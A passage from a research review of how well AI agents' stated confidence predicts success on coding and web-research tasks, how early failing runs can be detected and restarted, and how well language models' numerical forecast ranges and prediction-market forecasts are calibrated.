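| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

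During the run, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, as average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. GPT's estimates were lower and better calibrated at the 75% mark than at 25%, with ECE falling from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both points. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 while its confidence fell.

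Estimates made before the work seemed to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the agent making the earlier estimates had seen less. The AUROCs were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. These figures are imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95% intervals for GPT run from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Claude's are about as wide. In the full paper, Kaddour and colleagues write only that earlier estimates tend to be better, but the abstract they published on the conference's website omits that qualification.

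One explanation is that a finished patch looks convincing. On a task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact internal name it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the second agent to find faults in the finished patch before estimating its chance of being correct. On one task where the patch also failed, the ordinary reviewer gave the one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

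Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their average estimates by 12 to 15 points and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for all three. But most of the patches were wrong, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would also have improved calibration. The request adds information only if it lowers confidence more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

| Model | Fall on correct patches | Fall on incorrect patches | AUROC without and with bug search |
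|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug search only shifted the estimates down. Its ECE was 0.30, far worse than the 0.01 from rescaling the ordinary estimates, although Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the rescaling on fresh tasks. The bug search also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For Gemini and Claude, it may have exposed real faults, but the differences between good and bad patches could be due to chance.

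For GPT, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave the best discrimination between successes and failures (an AUROC of 0.68) but the worst ECE, 0.44. The higher estimate might therefore be useful for choosing which patches to review, but it is a poor guide to the actual probability of success.

Asking several models does not solve the problem either. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome, pass or fail, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

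### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Both drifts are errors, because a calibrated agent's average confidence over a fixed set of runs stays the same. Its confidence should rise, on average, in runs that will succeed and fall in runs that will fail. If 35% of runs succeed and confidence in those rises by an average of 26 points, confidence in the others must fall by an average of 14. The Sonnet models' confidence rose on both successes and failures, and the second agent's fell on both. A fall towards the true success rate improves later estimates, but if the fall is predictable, the agent should have started lower. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell below the true rate and was ten points too low at the 75% mark.

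The two studies differed in several ways at once.

| | Rising confidence | Falling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimated | The agent doing the work | A second agent on the same model |
| When | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| What the prompt asked | The chance of fixing the bug with the remaining calls | Whether the approach was sound, with attention to signs of confusion |
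| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Models | Claude Sonnet models | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Runs that finish early can make the average estimate drift, but not in these studies. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish by step 20 and 80% of them succeed, while only 30% of the other 40 do. The overall success rate is 60%, so a calibrated agent's estimates start at an average of 60%. After step 20, the average for the unfinished runs alone would fall to 30%, which would be correct for those runs. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by keeping each agent's last estimate in the average after the agent submitted its work. Kaddour and colleagues measured progress as a share of each run, so every run counted at every point.

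Their method has a different weakness, because an agent can't tell when it is 75% of the way through. A second agent shown the first three-quarters of a transcript may see no working fix and not realise that one is coming soon. This might account for some of the fall.

Whether the acting agent or a second one makes the estimate matters less than one might expect. The acting agents in *Last Step Matters* also lost confidence in the second half of their runs, so falling confidence is not limited to outside judges. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the confidence an agent stated in its answer at the end of a run with the judgment of a separate call to the same model, which read the record. The table averages the results for four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

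| Tasks | AUROC, own estimate | AUROC, second call | ECE, own estimate | ECE, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| AppWorld | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of judge. ScienceWorld is a simulated science laboratory. On AppWorld, a failed run often shows no obvious sign of failure. The SWE-bench results come from patches written in a single call, so they don't show how the two kinds of judge would compare on a long coding run.

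Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini judge 25 patches from each model. Both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's higher ratings for its own patches may therefore reflect better patches rather than favouritism.

The question and the evidence probably explain more than who makes the estimate. Claude's average rose from 17% at the 75% mark to 61% at the end of the work, although a second agent made both estimates. At 75%, that agent was checking an unfinished attempt for signs of confusion, and at the end it was judging a finished patch. The request to find bugs changed only the question and moved the average by no more than 15 points, so the evidence may have mattered more than the wording.

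Committing to an action might make an agent more confident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the success rate. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify the actions they have chosen instead of criticising them. That would fit the slow rise in the Sonnet models' confidence on tasks they were failing, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's confidence fell. Neither of the two main studies changed the judge, the question and the tasks one at a time, so the causes remain uncertain.

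### Newer models and predicted scores

The closest data for newer models are predicted scores, not probabilities of success. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then rated their own work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with the share of hidden tests each program passed. The average errors for the last two models below come from *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post about the same experiments. The last column adds each error to the actual score.

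| Model | Average actual score | Average error | Implied self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 20 points too high | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 20 points too high | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 7 points too high | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 11 to 15 points too low | 82% to 86% |

The self-ratings stay between about 80% and 90%, while the actual scores range from 61% to 97%. Opus 5 rated itself below its actual score, but that score was 97%, so it could not have overrated itself by more than three points. It may rate itself much as its predecessor did while writing better programs. On php-src, a particularly hard program, Opus 5 and Sol each rated themselves at about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

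The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the prompt between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rated themselves at the end of the task, based on their "own sense of effort", while Sol and Opus 5 answered a separate question afterwards. A reader commenting on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* suggested that asking a model how well it did may imply that the work was poor. A score of 80% also differs from an 80% chance of success, since a program that passes 80% of its tests has still failed if the user needs all of them to pass.

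### Confidence against task length

No known study, including these, breaks down the confidence agents state before a task by the task's length. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, its estimates for the longest half of its tasks must have averaged at least 97%, so its confidence fell little with length, if at all. The other two models averaged 70% and 64%, so their confidence could have fallen much more.

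Their AUROCs are weak evidence of how well they took task length into account. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the short tasks in a set and a tenth of the long ones, with equal numbers of each. It would get an AUROC of 0.74 just by giving every short task a higher probability than every long one. GPT and Claude scored 0.62 and 0.64 before starting. Perhaps they took little account of length, or perhaps the tasks were too alike for length to matter. But the upper ends of their intervals are 0.75 and 0.78, so they may have used length quite well.

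If an agent's stated confidence hardly changes with task length, the gap between its confidence and its success rate must change, because success rates fall as tasks get longer. An agent with a one-hour time horizon on METR's curve succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. If it always says 70%, it is 10 points too low on the 15-minute tasks and 50 points too high on the four-hour ones. On a set of tasks that it completes 70% of the time, it would look perfectly calibrated. The average gap on one benchmark therefore can't show how an agent's confidence responds to length.

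Forecasts of running time are closer to a direct test. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then ran the tasks separately without a time limit. The tasks ranged from exam questions to machine-learning research.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too high | Typical error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | factor of 2.6 | 0.89 |
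| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | factor of 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | factor of 3.8 | 0.89 |

The slope shows how forecasts grow with actual time when both are on logarithmic scales. If a task takes ten times as long, its forecast is ten times as long with a slope of 1, and about eight times as long with a slope of 0.89. All three agents' forecasts rose nearly in proportion to the actual times, so these agents can tell a long task from a short one to some extent.

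Earlier models did much worse on a narrower set of tasks. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs, they forecast around an hour and a half for most of them, and their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8 seemed well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' forecasts for much shorter tasks were four to seven times the actual duration, often minutes for work that took seconds.

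Predicting running time accurately is not enough to predict success. An agent might correctly expect one task to take ten times as long as another and still give it a 90% chance of success. Running time also depends on when the agent decides to stop. When rebuilding programs, Sol often stopped after about half an hour, almost regardless of the program. An agent that gives up early will have a short run and a low chance of success, whereas shorter runs usually go with a higher chance of success.

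To use a success curve like METR's, an agent would need to estimate how long the task would take a person. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to estimate both this and their own running time. On average, Fable 5 estimated about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For long tasks, the ratio grew to about ten, and for some it was far larger. Fable 5 expected to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast version of the Lua programming language, in 8 hours and estimated that a human would need 4,000. An agent that looked up its chances using its own running time would treat this as an eight-hour task and be far too confident. The researchers did not compare the human estimates with measured human times, so it isn't clear how much better an agent's predictions would be if it used those estimates instead.

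Researchers could test this directly, without new runs, by grouping the confidence estimates that Barkan and colleagues collected after the first tool call by task length. SWE-bench Verified already sorts its tasks by how long annotators thought a fix would take an engineer, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human task times from models' results, puts the leading models of late 2025 at 80% success on tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% on tasks of about two hours. If those models were calibrated, their average confidence should fall by about 30 percentage points between the two lengths. However, few SWE-bench Verified tasks take more than an hour, so researchers could learn little from the result about a two-day project.

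## How early a failing run can be recognised

An agent that starts a long task too confident can still limit the wasted work and damage if it notices early that the run is failing. Suppose the billing system takes 200 steps and the agent misreads the specification at step 10. A warning at step 20 avoids 180 steps of wasted work and may come before the agent has changed a database or emailed a customer, whereas by step 200 the user can only learn not to trust the result.

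### Confidence halfway and at the end

*Last Step Matters* tracks several warning signs over long runs. Five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, answered 646 questions by searching the web and reading pages. The questions came from HLE, BrowseComp (which asks for hard-to-find facts) and BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Average run length ranged from 14 steps on HLE to 32 on BrowseComp, and success rates ranged from 32% to 50%.

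At every tool call, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and checked how far the answers from the eight attempts agreed. To compare runs of different lengths, they divided every run of at least 11 steps into tenths. At each tenth, they measured how well the stated confidence and the token measures separated eventual successes from failures.

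At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Token probabilities did worse in almost every pairing. Agreement between attempts did better only on HLE, and it requires eight finished runs. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and at the 90% mark all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

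*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) had already found that the last step was the most informative in ALFWorld. Final confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for average confidence over the run.

In *Last Step Matters*, the agents' average confidence halfway through a run was 77%, while their success rate was 31%. This gap does not clearly show overconfidence, because the prompt in the main experiments asked how likely the next action was to turn up relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent could find relevant information in 77% of its searches and still fail most questions. The researchers also asked one model, on two benchmarks, whether its current line of search would lead to the correct answer. The AUROC again stayed low until near the end, so the wording does not explain the weak early signal. This second question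 still leaves out the chance of succeeding by another route, so neither version quite measures an agent's confidence that the run will succeed.

### Changes of direction

The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. One BrowseComp question asks for a headmaster who served from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

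| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Repeats the search in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters whose pupils won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches to a search that combines both clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Looks for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
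| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

The agent gave its lowest rating to the search that led to the answer. A user who stopped at step 4 because confidence was falling would have ended a run that went on to succeed.

The researchers looked for such switches by searching the agents' text for 24 patterns of wording, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked 200 runs by hand and found that almost all the switches the method reported were real, but that it missed about a quarter of all switches. The method found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs, with averages of 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per run.

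In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. It then rose steadily, and five steps after the switch it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Since harder questions cause more switching, the researchers also grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. The AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, going from 0.54 to 0.82 on questions of medium difficulty.

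This timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody can identify the last switch until the run is over, and the steps after it are nearest the end, when the agent has seen the most evidence, so confidence might become more informative there even without a switch. On HLE, confidence was also uninformative until late, though most runs had no detected switch. However, the longer HLE runs in the AUROC analysis may have switched more often.

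### Undecided outcomes and poor self-knowledge

A low AUROC halfway through a run doesn't by itself show that an agent judges its own work badly. If every run still had a 31% chance of success at that point, a perfect forecaster would say 31% each time and score 0.50. If half the runs had a 22% chance and the other half a 40% chance, it would score 0.61. For medicine, *Risk prediction for individual patients* gives an AUROC of 0.67 for forecasts that match patients' true risks if those risks follow a bell curve, and 0.93 if nearly all of them are very low or very high.

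Average confidence is a better test of self-knowledge when outcomes are still undecided. Halfway through, a perfect forecaster's estimates of the chance of success would average 31%, not 77%, no matter how uncertain the outcome of each run was.

In *Last Step Matters*, GLM-4.7 succeeded in 5% of its attempts at the hard BrowseComp questions, 50% at the medium ones and 91% at the easy ones. With equal numbers of runs in each group, a forecaster who knew only the group would have an AUROC of 0.88. This somewhat overstates what an agent could achieve, because the groups come from the same results that the forecaster would be predicting, and an agent may not be able to tell how hard a question is. Still, much of the outcome clearly depended on the question, and the agents' confidence halfway through a run reflected little of that.

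The run records also contained information that the agents' confidence did not reflect. The researchers had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to each point and assess the risk of failure from signs such as repeated unsuccessful searches.

| Share of the run completed | AUROC, agent's confidence | AUROC, outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
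| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

So the signal halfway through a run is weak at least partly because agents assess themselves poorly, which better prompts or training might improve. Hathidara, for example, trains agents to predict at every step whether they will eventually succeed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how open the outcome of a coding run still is at different steps. They took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on bugs that it sometimes fixed. For each run, they rebuilt the state of the code at various steps and let the agent continue from each one repeatedly, for about 330 continuations per run. The share that succeeded is an estimate of the true chance of success at that step, which the agent's running confidence should match.

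The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one case, the chance fell from 28% to zero when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program. It took a median of six steps after the largest drop before the researchers could show that the chance had fallen below 15% for good. Most of these failures were therefore settled well before the end, although in 30 of the runs the chance fell gradually over several steps instead of collapsing at one.

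A run's outcome can be settled, however, before anyone can detect it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, mostly in coding. Within the first few steps, trained monitors had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did no better. Most of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found were ordinary acts of reading from which the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

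Comparing runs of the same task matters because a high AUROC across many tasks may only reflect differences in their difficulty. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, a score based only on how often the model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.95 across all tasks. Within a task, its AUROC was 0.50, because every run got the same score. Such a score can help a user decide which tasks to give an agent, but not whether to stop a run in progress.

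### Restarting afterwards or stepping in midway

Even an accurate warning can do harm if the response to it disrupts runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

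In a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, intervening rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, so intervening could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and adding a warning message in the full test raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where agents fail much less often, the same approach cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 points, even though the model that issued the warnings had an overall AUROC of 0.94.

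If a user stopped every run whose stated confidence was below the threshold halfway through, they would stop many runs that would have succeeded. The next table applies the average detection rates in *Last Step Matters* to 100 runs, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed, and shows roughly how many of each would trigger a warning.

| When | Threshold | Failures flagged, out of 62 | Successes flagged, out of 38 |
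|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 | 33 |
| At the end | 80% | 29 | 2 |
| At the end | 90% | 47 | 6 |

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's confidence only at the end of an attempt. If it is below a threshold, the method starts the task again, for up to ten attempts. In one version, the agent also sees its earlier low-confidence answers and must find a different one. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the method returns the answer with the highest confidence. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, as long as correct answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones.

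On BrowseComp, the version that rules out earlier answers raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 54.5%, using 3.9 attempts per question on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 29.5% to 41.8% with 5.7 attempts. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 36.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Ruling out earlier answers can reduce accuracy when one of them was right. On BrowseComp-zh, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 54.3% this way, compared with 59.2% when it restarted with no memory of earlier attempts and 59.9% by majority vote.

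AUQ, a method from Zhang and colleagues, intervenes during a run. At each step, the agent states its confidence and writes down its doubts. If its confidence is too low, it generates three new versions of the action that address those doubts, then chooses among them based on how much they agree and how confident it is in each. In the researchers' own tests, which covered several models, success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% in ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% in WebShop. But reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so the confidence the agent states afterward is less trustworthy.

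*Last Step Matters* compares the two methods using two models on all three of its question sets. The researchers set the threshold at 80% for AUQ and 90% for restarts, and counted every step, including those spent reconsidering or restarting. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts allowed. At its 80% threshold, AUQ would have interrupted all four searches that led to Francis Bartels. The comparison covers only one way of intervening, so a better early signal or a gentler response could still change the result.

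### Coding, lasting changes and unknown run lengths

Restarting works well for web research because searching doesn't change the web. If an agent can take irreversible actions, waiting for its final confidence may do more harm than several false alarms, and the best time to check is before each of those actions.

Coding agents may also give earlier signs of failure. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. *Last Step Matters* suggests that changing files commits an agent to its approach, so its early confidence stays relevant. Agents did switch direction less often than on BrowseComp (2.1 times per run versus 8.5), but they switched more often than on HLE, where early confidence was a poor guide, so the number of switches can't be the whole explanation. Error messages and test results may also help. Not every coding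 benchmark shows a useful early signal, since Kaddour and colleagues' midway estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex were close to guessing.

A monitor trained to recognise failing coding runs can save some of the tokens they would use. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small separate model to read the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data included how many of the relevant tests the unfinished patch would pass. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens for four agents. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% from stopping runs that had gone on too long.

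Stopping a run early helps more when the next run can use its edits. Wang and colleagues also tried a more sensitive setting of the monitor, which stops about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch after each alarm barely raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect the old edits and choose whether to use them, the rate reached 71.8%, using 44% more tokens than a single run. The old edits preserved useful work from runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake.

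The benefit of restarting a failing run depends on the timing. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting failed runs as soon as a new attempt had clearly better odds than continuing would raise expected success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks. This assumes that nobody restarts a run that would have succeeded, and finding the right moment took hundreds of continuations per run. When they restarted at the first mistake identified by models such as GPT-6 Astra, expected success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Two of these models reported a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

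Saving tokens is also easier than solving more tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an agent with a fixed token budget that already chose its tasks by their estimated difficulty and token use. Letting a monitor stop runs after five steps increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what any early monitor achieved.

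A live run's final length is unknown, so nobody can place a checkpoint at a percentage of it. Such a checkpoint can also leak information about the outcome, since failed runs are often longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed step where it had seen about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61. The halfway results in *Last Step Matters* may therefore be better than a user could get from the same signals in a live run.

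It is unclear whether early warnings will improve as models do. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the more capable the model, the harder it was to tell its failed runs from its successful ones on the same task. In *Last Step Matters*, Kimi K2.6 had the highest success rate, and its confidence halfway through a run predicted the outcome better than any other model's, with an AUROC of 0.67. That figure compares runs across different questions, so Kimi may have been better at recognising hard questions rather than failing runs.

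## Forecasts and plans that reach further ahead

If the company that wants the billing system also asks how many customers will use it next year, the agent should answer with a range. How much that range should widen with each extra month depends on how the number of customers changes over time.

### How fast a range should widen

Suppose a company's backlog of complaints follows a random walk, rising or falling each day by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent changes add up, so the variance after h days is hσ² and the standard deviation is σ√h. If the changes follow a bell curve, the 90% range extends 1.645σ√h either side of today's value, so it doubles in width when the forecast reaches four times as far ahead.

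Other quantities return to an average, as temperature does. If a fraction φ of today's distance from the average remains tomorrow, the variance of a forecast h days ahead is

σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²).

The variance of the forecast error levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), the quantity's long-run variance, while the centre of the forecast range moves to the long-run average. For an event with a constant rate λ, such as a server failure, the chance of at least one by day h is 1 − e^(−λh). The table uses σ = 1, φ = 0.9 and λ = 0.05 per day.

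| Days ahead | Random walk, 90% range | Returning to average, 90% range | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.6 | ±1.6 | 5% |
| 4 | ±3.3 | ±2.8 | 18% |
| 16 | ±6.6 | ±3.7 | 55% |
| 64 | ±13.2 | ±3.8 | 96% |

For a forecast 64 days ahead, an agent that treated a mean-reverting quantity as a random walk would give a range about three and a half times too wide. If it instead treated a random walk as mean-reverting, its 90% range would contain the outcome only 36% of the time. The two ranges are identical one day ahead, so the agent can't discover either mistake by checking its one-day forecasts.

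Errors in weather forecasts grow as the forecasts reach further ahead, but they eventually level off. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the typical error of an operational forecast rose from 0.56°C six hours ahead to 2.42°C ten days ahead, about the same as the error from using long-run averages as the forecast. If the errors had grown like a random walk, they would have reached 3.5°C at ten days.

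The formulas assume that the agent knows σ, φ and λ. If a random walk also has a steady trend that the agent must estimate, the forecast error from that estimate grows in proportion to h instead of √h. With σ = 1 and a standard error of 0.2 per day in the trend, the 90% range at four days is ±3.5, hardly wider than if the trend were known. At 64 days it is ±24.8 instead of ±13.2.

### Yes/no questions and the base rate

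When an agent knows little about a yes/no question, its forecast should be close to the base rate, which is how often such events happen, even if that is far from 50%. Suppose a website is overloaded on 10% of days, and half of any risk above that level carries over to the next day. If the site is overloaded today, the chance of overload h days from now is 10% + 90% × 0.5^h. That is 55% tomorrow, 33% the day after and just under 11% in a week. If the agent forecast 50% for a week ahead to reflect its uncertainty, it would be almost five times too high.

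The base rate for an event happening by a deadline depends on how far away the deadline is. The chance of the server failure in the table rises from 5% to 96% as the deadline moves from one day to 64 days away, so an agent with no other information should give failure a higher probability when the deadline is later.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the base rate gets a low Brier score and can be hard to beat when most of the questions in a set have the same answer.

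News can make a model's forecast worse. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 questions with and without news. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index, then near 6,000, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, partly because few trading days remained. After reading headlines about record highs, it answered yes.

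### How often language models' ranges contain the answer

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. For each question, the model gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer.

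No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's ranges would have to be about 31% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's nearly twice as wide.

The models gave wider ranges where their central estimates were further off, but not wide enough, especially for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Naming the confidence level in the prompt helped, as GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68% when the prompt did not ask for 90% confidence.

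Coverage was about 86% on questions where the models searched for news once, and 65% where they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions, since a model can stop searching once it finds a clear answer. If so, the models responded to harder questions by searching more, but still didn't widen their ranges enough.

Qin and Andriushchenko do not report coverage by distance to resolution, although grouping the answers by date would require no new forecasts. Even then, calendar distance would be only a rough guide to uncertainty. One question was how many deaths in the Air India crash officials would have confirmed by October 2025. The crash happened in June, so the answer was largely known before the news archive ended.

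Studies of statistical models report results by forecast distance, and their findings differ on whether coverage falls as distance grows. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared three models of birth rates. For populations that started with moderately low fertility, one model's 80% ranges contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast. For populations that started with high fertility, all three models had close to 80% coverage at long range. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a Google model for extending sequences of numbers, on simulated data. Its 80% ranges had 79% coverage one step ahead and 81% on average over 12 steps. But coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%, so the average stayed steady partly because errors cancelled out.

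### Forecast scores as the date approaches

Prediction markets offer a comparison for forecasts made at every distance from an event. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with market prices on 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous forecast and the market's close. An event added 16 days before the close gets forecasts at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, and so on until the gap between forecasts reaches a set minimum.

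The models' and the market's Brier scores generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them near the end. Yang and colleagues attribute the market's late lead to traders absorbing breaking news faster. Over all forecasts made at least three hours ahead, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

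The models saw the market price and a selection of news before answering, so their early lead is less impressive than it sounds. A forecaster that starts from the market price can beat the market by making a few good corrections, even if it could not match the market on its own. Forecasts made at different distances also cover different sets of events, because only events that opened early can have forecasts from far ahead.

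*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 150 markets, at five points in each market's life, without showing them the market prices. The table gives a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive score means the model beat the market.

| Share of the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
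| 1% | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.60 | −0.51 |
| 99% | −0.83 | −0.96 | −0.73 |

Four of the ten models beat the market at the start and none did at the end. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small early leads could be due to chance. The checkpoints are also set as fractions of how long each market was open, which ranged from 2 to 337 days, so the halfway point could be one day before the close or more than five months before it.

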